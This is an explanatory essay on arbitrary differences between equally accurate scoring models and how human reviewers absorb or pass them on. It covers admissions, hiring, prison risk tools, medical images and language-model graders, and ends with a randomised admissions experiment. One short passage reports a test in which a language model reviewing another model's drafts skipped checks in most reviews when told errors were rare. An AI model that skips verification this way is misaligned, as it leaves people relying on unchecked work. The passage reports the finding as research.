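# When human review fails to absorb arbitrariness in algorithmic decisions

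## Arbitrary differences between equally good models, and what a reviewer can do with them

Universities, employers, lenders, hospitals and prisons use statistical models to score people before making decisions about them. A score is a prediction, such as the chance that a borrower will repay, and a recommendation is a proposed action based on that prediction. In many high-stakes settings, formal authority over the decision rests with a reviewer, a person who sees the algorithm's output before deciding. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Virginia Tech, which pairs human essay readers with an AI-supported scoring system and leaves final decisions to admissions professionals.

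Organisations often defend human review as a safeguard, arguing that a person can correct for the algorithm's flaws. One flaw is that part of any score is arbitrary, because it comes from modelling choices, retraining, chance or clerical slips and has nothing to do with the person scored. A reviewer absorbs this variation if it does not change their decisions, and otherwise passes it on. How much there is to absorb depends on how much the scores from equally good models differ.

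### One applicant, two models

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, imagine 1,000 people applying for a job, ten of them well qualified. One model shortlists all ten except Juan, and another shortlists all ten except Alice. Each model makes one mistake, so the employer can't choose between them on accuracy, but the choice determines whether Juan or Alice gets an interview.

Models of similar overall accuracy can give different predictions for the same individual, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. A Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small margin ε of the best available model's error. It is named after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime.

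Researchers often measure disagreement within the set in two ways, which can give very different impressions of the same models. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least two models in the set conflict. Self-consistency is the chance that two models drawn at random agree about a given person. If 77 models give the same prediction for someone and one gives a different prediction, that person counts toward ambiguity even though their self-consistency is close to 100%.

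### How large the differences are

Lee and colleagues trained two models to predict admission to a selective US university. One used a single year of applications, and the other used that year and the year before. The university then showed its admissions officers one score or the other at random. On a validation set, the chance that an admitted applicant outscored a rejected one was 87% under one model and 88% under the other. Across 19,545 new applications, with scores grouped into tenths (deciles), the models put 73.2% of applicants in different deciles. The average gap was about one and a half deciles, and by the paper's counts, roughly one applicant in five had a gap of three or more. Some of this disagreement reflects real differences between the two years' applicants, so it overstates the effect of chance, but an institution still gets this disagreement when it retrains a model.

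Chance alone can make equally accurate models disagree. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained fifty copies of the same neural network on the same medical images, changing only the random numbers that set the starting values of its last layer. They repeated this for five kinds of image and four network designs. Statistical tests showed no significant difference in accuracy between the copies, apart from two models in one combination of image type and network design. Depending on the image type and network design, the copies failed to agree unanimously on between 1.2% (blood cells) and 50% (breast ultrasound) of images.

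Accuracy explains part of that range. When a yes-or-no question has a true answer, two models can disagree about a case only if one of them is wrong, so very accurate models have little room to differ. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found fairly mild multiplicity even for recidivism, where one would expect it to be severe because recidivism is noisy and hard to predict. Using data from RisCanvi, a risk tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009, they built 78 candidate replacements with similar accuracy and similar fairness across groups. Two randomly chosen models agreed about a randomly chosen person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people.

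They also worked out how bad things could have been. Suppose r of K models misclassify a person. Then r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. Total disagreement is greatest when the errors spread evenly over everyone, so that each person has about the same number of models wrong about them. Call that number μ, which equals K times the average error rate. When μ is a whole number, average self-consistency cannot fall below

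1 − μ(K − μ) / [K(K − 1)/2].

If 78 models are each wrong about a third of people, roughly the error rate of the simpler scoring models in the same study, then μ is 26 and the floor is 55%. The observed 91% is far higher because the models tended to be wrong about the same people. Their disagreements were concentrated among people with scores near the cut-off, the score at which a label, recommendation or default action changes. The models still gave widely different weights to the same facts about a prisoner.

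Singh and Castillo suggest one reason the disagreement was mild: they admitted only models in which worse indicators could never lower the risk score and error rates were similar across groups, which left fewer models to choose from. Their result covers one prison system and one family of simple linear models. Earlier studies they cite, using other recidivism data, often found much more disagreement. Their 9% disagreement also doesn't show that prisons have a smaller problem than admissions, where the figure was 73.2%, because the admissions figure counts any move between ten bands and the prison figure counts only moves across a single cutoff.

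Choices made before training also affect multiplicity. In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2026) found that the method used to fill in missing values could shift multiplicity from 14% to 24% in an income-prediction task. An organisation can check for such effects with fairly little work. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that a small number of models gives a reasonable estimate, provided they vary in both data and settings.

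### When a language model does the scoring

A language model may also give the same file different scores on different runs. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) describes a test in which each model graded the same homework from 23 students five times. With gpt-4.1, 15 students received the same score every time, and no score varied by more than one point. With gpt-5, also released in 2025, only three students received the same score every time, and scores varied by up to five points. The difference corresponded to a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. gpt-4.1 could run at zero, while the gpt-5 models in the test required at least one.

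Other measurements are much more reassuring. In *Explain Your Code* (2026), scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.3 points when the same oral examination transcript was re-marked, compared with 8.8 points or more between students. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* found identical results across trial runs at temperature zero. But *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that one model's repeated essay rankings at that setting correlated at about 0.85, so some essays changed places.

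Repeatable scores can also hide an arbitrary choice made earlier, such as the choice of model or the wording of the prompt. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models reached different final judgments on 39% of résumés, although the paper does not establish that the models were equally good. Rewording the prompt made little difference to average validity in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), but individuals can trade places without changing the average, as Juan and Alice do.

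Formatting is another source of arbitrariness. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, wrote résumés for 102 invented candidates and presented each candidate's qualifications in several ways: wordier, in paragraphs, in polished prose, or with the garbling that document-conversion software introduces. Changing the presentation altered between 28.5% and 45.6% of pairwise comparisons, depending on the model, and 29.6% for the most accurate model tested. These were small open models, and about a fifth of the pairs were evenly matched by design, so a slight variation could change their order. Applicants have some control over their prose style, but they don't choose to have their files garbled on upload.

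### Arbitrary, wrong and biased

Arbitrariness differs from error. Under Lockfisch and colleagues' test, a prediction is arbitrary if an equally valid model could have made a different one. If all fifty copies of a network misread a scan, the reading is wrong but not arbitrary. If thirty copies read it correctly and twenty do not, a hospital that runs one of the thirty gives its patient a correct reading that is still arbitrary. The physics study shows the difference in essay marking, where the model that reproduced its own ranking at 0.85 agreed with the human ranking at only about 0.1.

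Bias shifts scores in a consistent direction, for instance against one group of applicants, and it can persist in every model trained on the same skewed records. Arbitrary variation may have no consistent direction, so a model can pass an audit for accuracy and group fairness while a particular person's score still depends on a random seed.

### Whether it wrongs anyone

Creel and Hellman argue that an isolated arbitrary decision seldom wrongs the person it affects. An algorithm follows rules, so the complaint cannot be that the decision was unconstrained. Applicants may have a claim to a predictable process, but only where the employer promised one or invited people to rely on it. The remaining complaint is that the tool serves the lender's or employer's own aims less well than it might. This is an odd complaint, since it implies that a lender owes borrowers a duty to be good at making money.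 It is even harder to object to either of two equally accurate models on this ground, because both serve the employer equally well. Creel and Hellman make an exception for special contexts such as criminal justice, where the stakes create a duty of accuracy.

Their verdict changes when arbitrary tools are used at scale. Juan can apply elsewhere if one employer screens him out for no good reason, but if many employers buy the same tool, or different tools trained on the same data, he may be rejected everywhere. When they wrote, more than a third of the Fortune 100 used one screening vendor, HireVue. For them, the wrong is shutting a person out of a whole area of opportunity. That harm needs a justification, and an arbitrary decision has none. They propose keeping several good models and picking one at random for each decision.

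The best objection to this argument is that it assumes people can go elsewhere. A prisoner seeking parole faces one system, and a patient in an emergency department faces one triage desk, so a single arbitrary decision against them leaves them no alternative. Creel and Hellman can reply that such cases fall under their exceptions, but the exceptions then cover much of the public sector. Gur-Arieh and Lee (2025), as Ganesh and colleagues report them, draw a similar line. They favor diversity among models where there are many deciders or where the question is one of values. With a single decider or a factual question, they prefer consistency, even if it rests on an arbitrary choice, because it maintains trust.

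For prisons, Singh and Castillo instead propose giving each person the lowest risk score that any model in the pool produces, on the principle that doubt favours the defendant. In their test data, this cut false alarms from 43% with the ordinary scoring models to 28%, but raised the share of missed reoffenders from 17% to 31%. So the objection succeeds for institutions with a monopoly over the decision, but it does not defeat the argument about hiring and lending.

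### What a reviewer can do

All the figures so far describe scores, not what happened to people after a reviewer looked at their files. Creel and Hellman observe that when an organisation sometimes follows its algorithm and sometimes sets it aside, the algorithm and the person together form one selection procedure. Whether Juan is treated arbitrarily depends on that combined procedure.

Suppose a reviewer receives Juan's file with a low score, but the other model would have given him a high one. If she reads the file and shortlists him, as she would have with the high score, she has absorbed the variation. If she rejects him because of the low score, she has passed the variation on. If she ignores the score and rejects him because she is stricter than a colleague who would have shortlisted him, she has replaced the model's arbitrariness with reviewer inconsistency, meaning differences in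 how reviewers, or one reviewer at different times, judge the same case.

Inconsistency of this kind can be as large as a model's error. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared the error in language models' essay marks with the typical gap between two trained human raters. On one of four essay sets, the human gap was 2.74 points and the best model's error was 2.63. On the other three, the human gap was smaller than any model's error. For Juan, an arbitrary rejection by a strict reader is no better than one by a model. On Creel and Hellman's view, it does have one advantage, because the next employer's reader will probably be strict about something else.

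Lee and colleagues supply a measure that separates absorbing from passing on. They call it algorithmic sensitivity:

AS = E[Y(higher score) − Y(lower score)]

Y is 1 for a favourable decision and 0 otherwise. Y(higher score) is the decision a person would get if the reviewer saw the more favourable of two scores, Y(lower score) is the decision the same person would get if the reviewer saw the other score, and E takes the average over people. If 40% of decisions are favourable when reviewers see the higher score and 30% are when they see the lower one, AS is 0.10. A value near zero means that the score shown does not change decisions on average, and a negative value means that showing the higher score makes favourable decisions less likely on average. Nobody can observe both decisions for the same person, so estimating AS requires a lottery or an accident to determine which score the reviewer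 sees.

Algorithmic sensitivity measures only whether the same file would have fared differently under another score, so it can be measured without knowing the correct decision. Researchers studying automation bias (the tendency to follow an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong) must first establish that the output was wrong. No one can do that in admissions, because a university weighs many aims at once and no later event shows who should have got in.

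AS cannot detect reviewer inconsistency, because it is zero for a reviewer who tosses a coin over every file, just as it is for one who never looks at the score. Opposite reactions by different reviewers can also cancel out. A positive AS is a problem only when the gap between the scores is arbitrary, since decisions ought to follow a higher score that rests on better information.

### Expertise, accountability and coupling

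Lee and colleagues found that admissions officers' decisions hardly changed with the score they were shown. They conjectured that the results could be very different where reviewers lack expertise or discretion, where the institution rewards mechanical compliance, or where scores are tightly tied to decisions. Their experiment did not vary any of these conditions.

Expertise here means how accurately the reviewer could judge the case without the algorithm. A mechanic who knows the sound of a worn bearing can tell when the garage computer has reported the wrong fault, but the car's owner usually cannot. Years of service are only a rough measure of expertise, because people can do a job for decades without learning which of their judgments were right.

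Accountability means having to answer for a decision, and its effect on reviewers depends heavily on what they must answer for. A doctor who must explain a missed diagnosis to colleagues answers for the quality of her judgment, which gives her a reason to consider more than the score. A call-centre worker whose supervisor counts every departure from the script answers for compliance. A reviewer in his position has a reason to follow the tool's recommendation rather than override it.

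Coupling is how directly a score fixes the outcome, through cut-offs, defaults, quotas or the difficulty of departing from it. A driving theory test with a fixed pass mark is tightly coupled because a candidate one point short fails, whatever the examiner thinks of her. Tight coupling is especially awkward at a cut-off because, in the recidivism results, equally good models disagreed most there. A score can also affect the outcome without going through the reviewer. In several Catalan cases that Singh and Castillo cite from press reports, evaluation teams lowered a prisoner's high RisCanvi score and gave their reasons, but prosecutors used the original score to oppose release.

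## What theory predicts about how much arbitrariness reaches the decision

Expertise, accountability and coupling work in different ways, and a constructed example can show the effect of each one separately. Its made-up numbers illustrate the direction of each effect and how the effects combine, but they do not estimate how real reviewers behave.

Suppose a university rates applicants from 0 to 100 and admits those above 50. Each applicant has a true merit on that scale, which nobody observes. A reviewer estimates it from the model's score and her own reading of the file, both of which contain errors. The standard deviation (SD) of these errors, a measure of their typical size, is 10 points for the model's score, 5 for an expert's reading, and 20 for a novice's.

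### How much weight a reviewer gives the score

A reviewer who wants to be as accurate as possible averages the two guides and gives more weight to the more accurate one:

assessment = w × score + (1 − w) × own reading

w = own error variance / (own error variance + score error variance)

Variance is the SD squared, so the expert's w is 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2 and the novice's is 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8. If a retrained model raises an applicant's score by 10 points, the expert's assessment rises by 2 points and the novice's by 8. If assessments are spread evenly from 0 to 100, this changes about 2% of the expert's decisions and 8% of the novice's, which are algorithmic sensitivities of 0.02 and 0.08. If the score alone determined the decision, sensitivity would be 0.10.

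The weighting rule is standard in statistics. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) use it in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* to model a reviewer who starts with a belief about a person and revises it after seeing a prediction. The prediction is an average from training data and would change with a different sample of cases, which is one source of arbitrary variation. Gillis and colleagues derive the expected error of the prediction alone and of the reviewer's final decision. Comparing the two shows that the variance from sampling reaches the decision multiplied by w². A reviewer who gives the prediction a weight w of 0.2 lets through 4% of that variance, and one with a w of 0.8 lets through 64%.

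The 2% and 8% depend on the 10-point gap and the even spread of assessments. Two models with independent errors of this size would differ by about 11 points on average, but models that tend to be wrong about the same people, like those Singh and Castillo built for Catalan prisons, would differ by less. More decisions would flip if assessments clustered near the cut-off. If they all fell between 40 and 60, as they might in a final round of selection, the 10-point gap would flip 10% of the expert's decisions and 40% of the novice's.

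The formula assumes that reviewers know how accurate they are. If they don't, the contrast between expert and novice could reverse. A novice who thinks she reads files like an expert will use a w of 0.2 and pass on little of the arbitrariness. An expert who underrates herself will use 0.8 and pass on as much as a novice who knows her own accuracy. The reviewer's confidence in her own reading keeps an arbitrary score out of the decision, and expertise helps only as far as her confidence matches it.

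The formula also assumes that errors in the model's score and in the reader's own reading are independent. If garbled text in a résumé distorts both, her reading cannot correct the score.

### Why ignoring the score can make decisions more arbitrary

A small w keeps the algorithm's errors out of the decision but lets more of the reviewer's own errors in. The error variance of the combined assessment is

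w² × score error variance + (1 − w)² × own error variance.

For the novice this is 64 + 16 = 80. If she ignored the score, it would be 400.

| Constructed example | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Error SD of own reading | 5 | 20 |
| Weight on the score (w) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Effect of a 10-point change in score | 2 points | 8 points |
| Decisions flipped | about 2% | about 8% |
| Error variance when using the score | 20 | 80 |
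| Error variance when ignoring the score | 25 | 400 |

Suppose two universities judge the same applicants, each with its own novice reviewer and its own model. The models are equally accurate, and all errors are independent. If both novices use their scores, the universities reach opposite decisions about roughly 10% of applicants. If both ignore their scores, the universities disagree about roughly 23%. With expert reviewers, the figures are 5% with scores and 6% without. Telling novices to ignore their scores would therefore reduce algorithmic sensitivity to zero but more than double the share of applicants whose result depends on chance.

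Lee and colleagues acknowledge that two different patterns of decision-making can produce a sensitivity near zero. In the example, an expert who weights the score properly and a novice who never looks at it would both have a sensitivity close to zero, though the novice's decisions would be far less reliable.

This argument depends on how much of a reviewer's error is specific to that reviewer. If confident prose sways every novice equally, replacing one novice with another leaves the resulting error unchanged, so that error is a shared mistake or a bias. Where novices share nearly all their errors, ignoring the score would make decisions less arbitrary but much less accurate.

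A better algorithm doesn't always reduce the arbitrariness that reviewers pass on, either. Say the score's error SD falls from 10 to 5, and the gap between equally good models halves from 10 points to 5. The novice's assessment now moves by 4.7 points instead of 8. But the expert's w rises from 0.2 to 0.5, so her assessment moves by 2.5 points instead of 2. Her decisions become more accurate but slightly more dependent on which model the university happened to choose. For a given reviewer, the amount passed on is greatest when the score is as accurate as the reviewer.

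### When departing from the recommendation is costly

So far the reviewer has cared only about being right, but many organisations also discourage reviewers from overriding the algorithm, for instance by requiring written reasons. Suppose the reviewer sees only a recommendation to admit or reject, and overrides it only when her own reading is more than 15 points on the other side of the cut-off of 50. She then follows the recommendation whenever her reading is between 35 and 65. If readings are spread evenly from 0 to 100, reversing the recommendation reverses 30% of decisions, whether she is an expert or a novice.

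This percentage has a different base from the earlier 2% and 8%, which are shares of all applicants whose scores rise by 10 points. Only about a tenth of those rises would move the score across the cut-off and reverse the recommendation.

An even spread of readings suits a clerical slip that reverses recommendations at random, but it poorly fits disagreements between good models, which tend to arise near the cut-off. If one model scores an applicant at 45 and another at 55, with independent errors, the applicant's true merit is probably close to 50. The expert's reading then falls between 35 and 65 about 92% of the time, and the novice's about 52%. Under this rule, the expert follows the recommendation more often than the novice because she correctly sees that the case is borderline.

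The fixed band of 15 points is also an assumption. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, instead derive the reviewer's behaviour from the costs she faces. Their reviewer might be a judge choosing between a safe action, jail, and a risky one, release. Jailing someone who would have behaved well costs c₁, and releasing someone who reoffends or fails to appear costs c₂. Without a recommendation, she releases the defendant if she thinks the chance of a bad outcome is at most c₁ / (c₁ + c₂), which is 50% when the two errors cost the same.

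A recommendation can affect her in two ways. It may tell her something about the defendant, which changes her belief. It also adds a personal cost to any mistake she makes against it. Call this cost Δ₁ for a needless jailing after a recommendation to release, and Δ₂ for a bad release after a recommendation to jail. The highest risk at which she will release then becomes

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ₂) if the algorithm recommends jail, and

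(c₁ + Δ₁) / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ₁) if it recommends release.

With ordinary costs of 1 and added costs of 2, these thresholds are 25% and 75%. A judge who puts a defendant's risk at 40% would release him if she had no recommendation. If the algorithm recommends jail, she jails him, even if the recommendation doesn't change her estimate of his risk. She follows the recommendation, whether it is jail or release, for any defendant whose risk she puts between 25% and 75%.

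McLaughlin and Spiess prove that raising the added costs never reduces adherence and never improves decisions by the organisation's own standard. If these costs are very high and the algorithm has much less information than the reviewer, giving a recommendation can be worse than giving none.

The penalties for departing from a recommendation can come from the institution. A doctor whose patient comes to harm is more exposed to a malpractice suit if she departed from accepted practice, and a hiring manager can more easily explain a bad hire if every indicator was favourable. A judge may also be penalised more for overriding a recommendation to jail than a recommendation to release, since nobody sees how a jailed defendant would have behaved on release. McLaughlin and Spiess cite Albright's finding that recommendations change how judges weigh risks in bail decisions. But the effect can arise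 without any threat of discipline. If a reviewer treats the recommended action as her reference point and feels losses from it twice as strongly as gains, the thresholds in the example become 33% and 67%.

Expertise matters again under these assumptions. In the university example, thresholds of 25% and 75% give the expert a band of about 3.4 points on either side of the cut-off and the novice a band of about 13.5, because the expert is surer of any given reading. If the recommendation adds nothing to their beliefs, a random reversal flips about 7% of the expert's decisions and 27% of the novice's, instead of 30% for both. For the applicant with scores of 45 and 55, it flips about 30% of the expert's decisions and 48% of the novice's. McLaughlin and Spiess likewise expect reviewers with less experience, or less information about a case, to depend more on recommendations.

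This protection exists because the added cost applies only to mistakes, so a reviewer who is certain can override freely. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a cost, d, for every override, whether right or wrong. The thresholds become (c₁ − d) / (c₁ + c₂) and (c₁ + d) / (c₁ + c₂). With ordinary costs of 1, a d of 0.5 again gives 25% and 75%. If d exceeds 1, the reviewer follows every recommendation, even one she knows is wrong, because overriding it costs more than the error. A supervisor who counts overrides can therefore make an expert pass on as much arbitrariness as a novice.

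Accountability for the quality of a judgment could instead reduce the reviewer's reliance on the algorithm if it makes her read more carefully. If the novice's error SD fell from 20 to 10, the weight she puts on the algorithm, w, would fall from 0.8 to 0.5, and the error variance of her decisions would fall from 80 to 50. She would then pass on less of the algorithm's arbitrariness and make better decisions.

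McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the algorithm withhold its recommendation when it is least sure. They prove that some rule of this kind does at least as well as the human or the algorithm alone, provided that withholding a recommendation has no added personal downside for the decision-maker. Such a rule could also reduce the effect of multiplicity. Two good models may still disagree about whether a case is clear enough for a recommendation, but switching between them would then replace a release recommendation with none, which moves the judge's threshold from 75% to 50% rather than to 25%. Fewer defendants fall between those two thresholds. However, more decisions rest on the judge's own reading of the case, which is a bad trade if she is a novice.

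### Cut-offs and files that nobody reads

Everything so far assumes that the reviewer reads every file. Suppose instead that reviewers really read 20% of files and approve the recommendation on the rest. Using the 30% from the fixed band, the share of reversed recommendations that reverse the decision is

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86, or 86%.

If reviewers read only 20% of files and choose them without regard to the score, at least 80% of the score's arbitrariness reaches the decision, even when the reviewers are perfect. Hiring better reviewers therefore makes little difference. A 10-point change in the score would flip 8.4% of decisions with experts and 9.6% with novices, compared with 2% and 8% if they read every file. If reviewers instead chose files near the cut-off, where good models tend to disagree, reading 20% could catch most of the reversals.

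A cut-off can also turn a tiny difference between models into opposite actions. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (Du, Ngo and Wu, 2024) describes a hypothetical hospital that treats patients whose predicted chance of illness is above one half. In one version of the example, half the patients are healthy and half are ill. Model A gives the healthy patients a 49% chance of illness and the ill ones 47%. Model B gives them 51% and 49%. The models are almost equally accurate, but with model A the hospital treats nobody, and with model B it treats all the healthy patients and none of the ill ones.

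Making the models agree does not solve the problem. Roth and colleagues (2023) designed a procedure that adjusts two models until their predictions nearly match, while lowering the models' overall prediction error. Here, both models end up with predictions of 51% and 49%. They now agree perfectly, but a hospital that started with model A makes more mistakes than before.

Two models can also disagree about whom to treat when each is calibrated for the decision, which means roughly that its average prediction is right both among the people it would select for treatment and among everyone else. Du and colleagues construct calibrated pairs that disagree about treatment for nearly half of all patients. Their procedure focuses on people for whom the two models imply different actions. In a test with two image classifiers for skin lesions, it reduced the loss from decisions by more than Roth and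 colleagues' procedure did.

These constructions prove that nearly identical predictions can lead to different actions, but not that they often do. They also assume a decision-maker who makes no assessment of her own and takes whatever action the prediction implies. A human reviewer who saw the numbers could easily absorb a two-point difference. At the university, it would move the expert's assessment by 0.4 points and the novice's by 1.6. If the screen showed only "treat" or "do not treat", the two predictions would appear to her as opposite advice, and the figures of 30% and 86% would become relevant. Showing the number is not a complete remedy, though, because a doctor may read a high risk score as an implicit recommendation, as McLaughlin and Spiess point out.

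### Better algorithms and reviewer effort

Reviewers can also choose how carefully to read, and several models predict less care when an algorithm helps or becomes more reliable. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a model by Lu and Tomlin in which a prediction machine may reduce managers' forecasting effort. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* presents research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on the "human-AI contracting paradox", in which motivating people to oversee AI can cost more as the AI becomes more reliable.

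Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyse the problem as one of pay. The algorithm's output is wrong with probability p. The reviewer, who would rather exert less effort, chooses an effort level e and catches an error with probability q(e). Her employer cannot see her effort and pays for accurate results. Careful reading improves the result only when the algorithm has made an error. If p is 1%, she has about ten chances in 1,000 cases to earn something by checking, and if p is 0.1%, she has about one. Yin and colleagues prove that when pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected payment needed to sustain effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Under more elaborate payments based on accuracy, the required payment still grows without limit as p approaches zero.

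An expert who skims a file may read it no better than a novice. Her error SD then rises from 5 to 20, and if she recognises this, her w rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The score then moves her assessment four times as far as it did when she read carefully.

Yin and colleagues suggest planting test cases in which the algorithm's output is deliberately wrong and paying reviewers a bonus for correcting them. The reviewer's reward for effort then depends on the share of test cases and the size of the bonus, even if the algorithm rarely errs by itself. In their simplest version, the chance of catching an error equals the share of test cases times the value of the bonus. If 5% of cases are tests and the bonus is worth 10 units to the reviewer, she catches half of all errors.

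These theoretical models concern errors, which overlap only partly with arbitrary variation. Where cases have right answers, a reviewer who looks for errors may also catch disagreements between predictive models. But in admissions, the employer has no measure of accuracy on which to base the reviewer's pay. Planted cases also require the employer to know the answers in advance, which is hardest in the borderline cases where good predictive models disagree.

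*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested related predictions on a language model reviewing another model's drafts. The reviewing model checked more when it was told the error rate was higher. When it was told the rate was 2%, it made no checks in three out of four reviews. According to the paper, the test provides no direct evidence about people.

### Biased reviewers and noisy advice

A reviewer's own bias can also change an algorithm's effect. In Gillis and colleagues' model, the reviewer believes that two groups differ more than they do. Suppose she expects a gap of 20 points between otherwise similar people, when the true gap is 5. A prediction that leaves out group membership gives her no information about the gap, so her decisions still differ by 20 points on average. If she sees a separate prediction for each group and weights it equally with her own belief (w = 0.5), the difference falls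 to 12.5 points. An organisation that applied the predictions directly would get the opposite ranking, with no gap from the group-blind prediction and a 5-point gap from the group-specific ones.

Preliminary results from an experiment by Gillis and colleagues fit this account. Participants estimated strangers' scores on a maths test using average scores from similar test-takers. When the averages combined men and women, participants rated men higher overall, although women had done better. When participants saw separate averages for men and women, the gap in their ratings was indistinguishable from zero. The experiment concerns bias, but the same reasoning applies to multiplicity. Two equally accurate models may lead to different decisions because only one contains the information that a particular reviewer lacks.

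Advice can be noisy as well as biased. Poodiack Parsons, Torenvlied and Bodini (2025), in *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*, simulate four officers who wander among 1,000 people and decide whether to detain those they meet. An officer starts with a suspicion z between 0 and 1 and revises it after receiving advice:

revised suspicion = z^β + random shock

The officer detains the person if the result is at least 0.5. A β of 1 is neutral, a lower value favours detention, and a higher value favours letting people go. Advice from a colleague includes a random shock of up to 0.25 or 0.5 in either direction, while advice from an algorithm has none.

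In the simulations, noise softened the effect of biased advice. Under the formula, if initial suspicions are spread evenly and β is 0.5, noiseless advice leads to detention in 75% of encounters, because every suspicion of 0.25 or more ends up above the cut-off. With the largest shocks, the figure falls to 67%, closer to the 50% that neutral advice would produce.

Poodiack Parsons and colleagues describe this as officers reverting to their prior beliefs. That is generous, because unlike the university's reviewers, who give an inaccurate score less weight, the officers do not give noisy advice less weight. The shocks only make their decisions more random. With a β of 0.5, an officer whose suspicion is 0.4 always detains the person after noiseless advice, and does so about 63% of the time after the noisiest advice. With noisier advice, officers detain fewer innocent people, but each person's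 treatment depends more on luck.

Noisier advice also did not make the total number of detentions vary more between simulations, because the shocks cancelled out over many encounters. An organisation that monitors only its overall rates of detention or admission could therefore miss much arbitrary variation.

In this comparison, Poodiack Parsons and colleagues assume that algorithms give noiseless advice, which they acknowledge is open to debate. The assumption does not fit a language model that gives the same file different scores on different runs. The simulations of noisy human advice match such a system more closely.

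## Field experiments that randomise the score a reviewer sees

To find out how far an arbitrary score moves reviewers, researchers have to change the score without changing the application. Observing reviewers at work is not enough. At the university that Lee and colleagues studied, admissions officers accepted a larger share of applicants at each higher score, but the same pattern would have appeared if no officer had ever looked at a score, because the models learned from past admissions decisions to predict future ones.

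### The admissions experiment

Lee and colleagues did this for 19,545 applications in the university's regular admissions round of 2021–22. Both models were gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Both used the same information from the application form, including grades, courses, essays, activities and family background. Neither used SAT or ACT scores, which applicants no longer had to submit, or recommendation letters, which only the officers could read. The models differed only in their training data, which covered one year of applications for Model 1 and two for Model 2.

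The researchers calculated both scores for every applicant in advance, on a scale from 1 to 10. A lottery with even odds then determined which score officers saw beside each application. They saw the Model 1 score for 9,765 applicants and the Model 2 score for 9,780, and did not know which model had produced the score they saw. The university described the scores as a rough guide to where officers should focus, for instance by reading high-scoring applications earlier. Officers kept full discretion over the decision.

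The lottery can affect only applicants whose two scores differ. The models gave 5,240 applicants the same score, and these people provide a check on the method, since their admission rates should not depend on the lottery. The rates differed by 0.34 percentage points, well within the range of chance. The other 14,305 applicants had one higher and one lower score. For them, Lee and colleagues estimated

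AS = ω₁ × D₁ + ω₂ × D₂.

Among applicants who scored higher under Model 1, D₁ is the admission rate when officers saw the higher score minus the rate when they saw the lower one. D₂ is the same difference among applicants who scored higher under Model 2. The weights ω₁ and ω₂ are the two groups' shares of all disagreements, 0.501 and 0.499. Each comparison stays within one group, so if one model tends to favour a certain kind of applicant, that cannot be mistaken for an effect of the displayed score.

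### Why the university could run the lottery

Lee and colleagues ruled out the more obvious experiment, in which officers would have seen a deliberately lowered score for some applicants, because it would have knowingly put real applicants at a disadvantage. They defended their own lottery because neither model was clearly better and no score could admit or reject anyone by itself. Model 2 did slightly better on past data but relied partly on older records that might have gone out of date. A research ethics board approved the study, and the university's admissions leaders helped design it because they wanted to know how sensitive their staff were to the scores.

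The first ground is stronger because the university had already decided to use a score, and without the experiment it would have had to choose one model for everybody with no better basis than a lottery. That choice would have affected some groups more than others, since Model 2 placed first-generation students and applicants from underrepresented minorities about half a decile higher, on average, than Model 1 did. A lottery at least gave every applicant an even chance of the better score. The second ground is weaker because a low score may influence the reviewer even if it cannot reject an applicant by itself, and nobody knew beforehand whether it would.

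### The results

Among applicants who scored higher under Model 1, officers admitted 4.48% of those shown with their higher score and 4.20% of those shown with their lower score. Among applicants who scored higher under Model 2, the figures were 4.27% and 3.71%. The pooled estimate of algorithmic sensitivity is +0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33 (p = 0.21). If the displayed score made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

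If officers were following the score, larger gaps between the two scores should have larger effects. Lee and colleagues found no such pattern. But in their breakdown, the signs for applicants who scored higher under Model 1 are the reverse of what the paper's own definition and admission rates imply. With those signs corrected, the effects of showing the higher score, in percentage points, are as follows.

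| Gap between scores (deciles) | Applicants | Model 1 higher | Model 2 higher | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 3,880 | +1.1 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| 3 | 2,213 | +3.7 | +1.0 | +2.4 |
| 4 | 1,156 | −2.8 | +3.7 | +0.4 |
| 5 | 462 | −3.8 | −4.7 | −4.3 |
| 6 | 164 | +2.4 | 0.0 | +1.2 |

The results are still erratic. The negative effect at five deciles comes from only twelve admitted applicants, and reviewers saw the lower score for eleven of them. But the corrected figures look less like pure noise than the printed ones, because the effects at two and three deciles are now positive whichever model gave the higher score. The combined effect for gaps of two to six deciles is about +1.1 points, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.3 to 1.9.

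That figure calls for caution because the split at two deciles was unplanned and other splits give different results. Where the scores differ by four deciles or more, the combined effect is about −0.7 points, which could easily be due to chance. A real response to the score should not disappear where the scores differ most. Still, the breakdown is weaker evidence that officers did not respond than the printed signs suggest.

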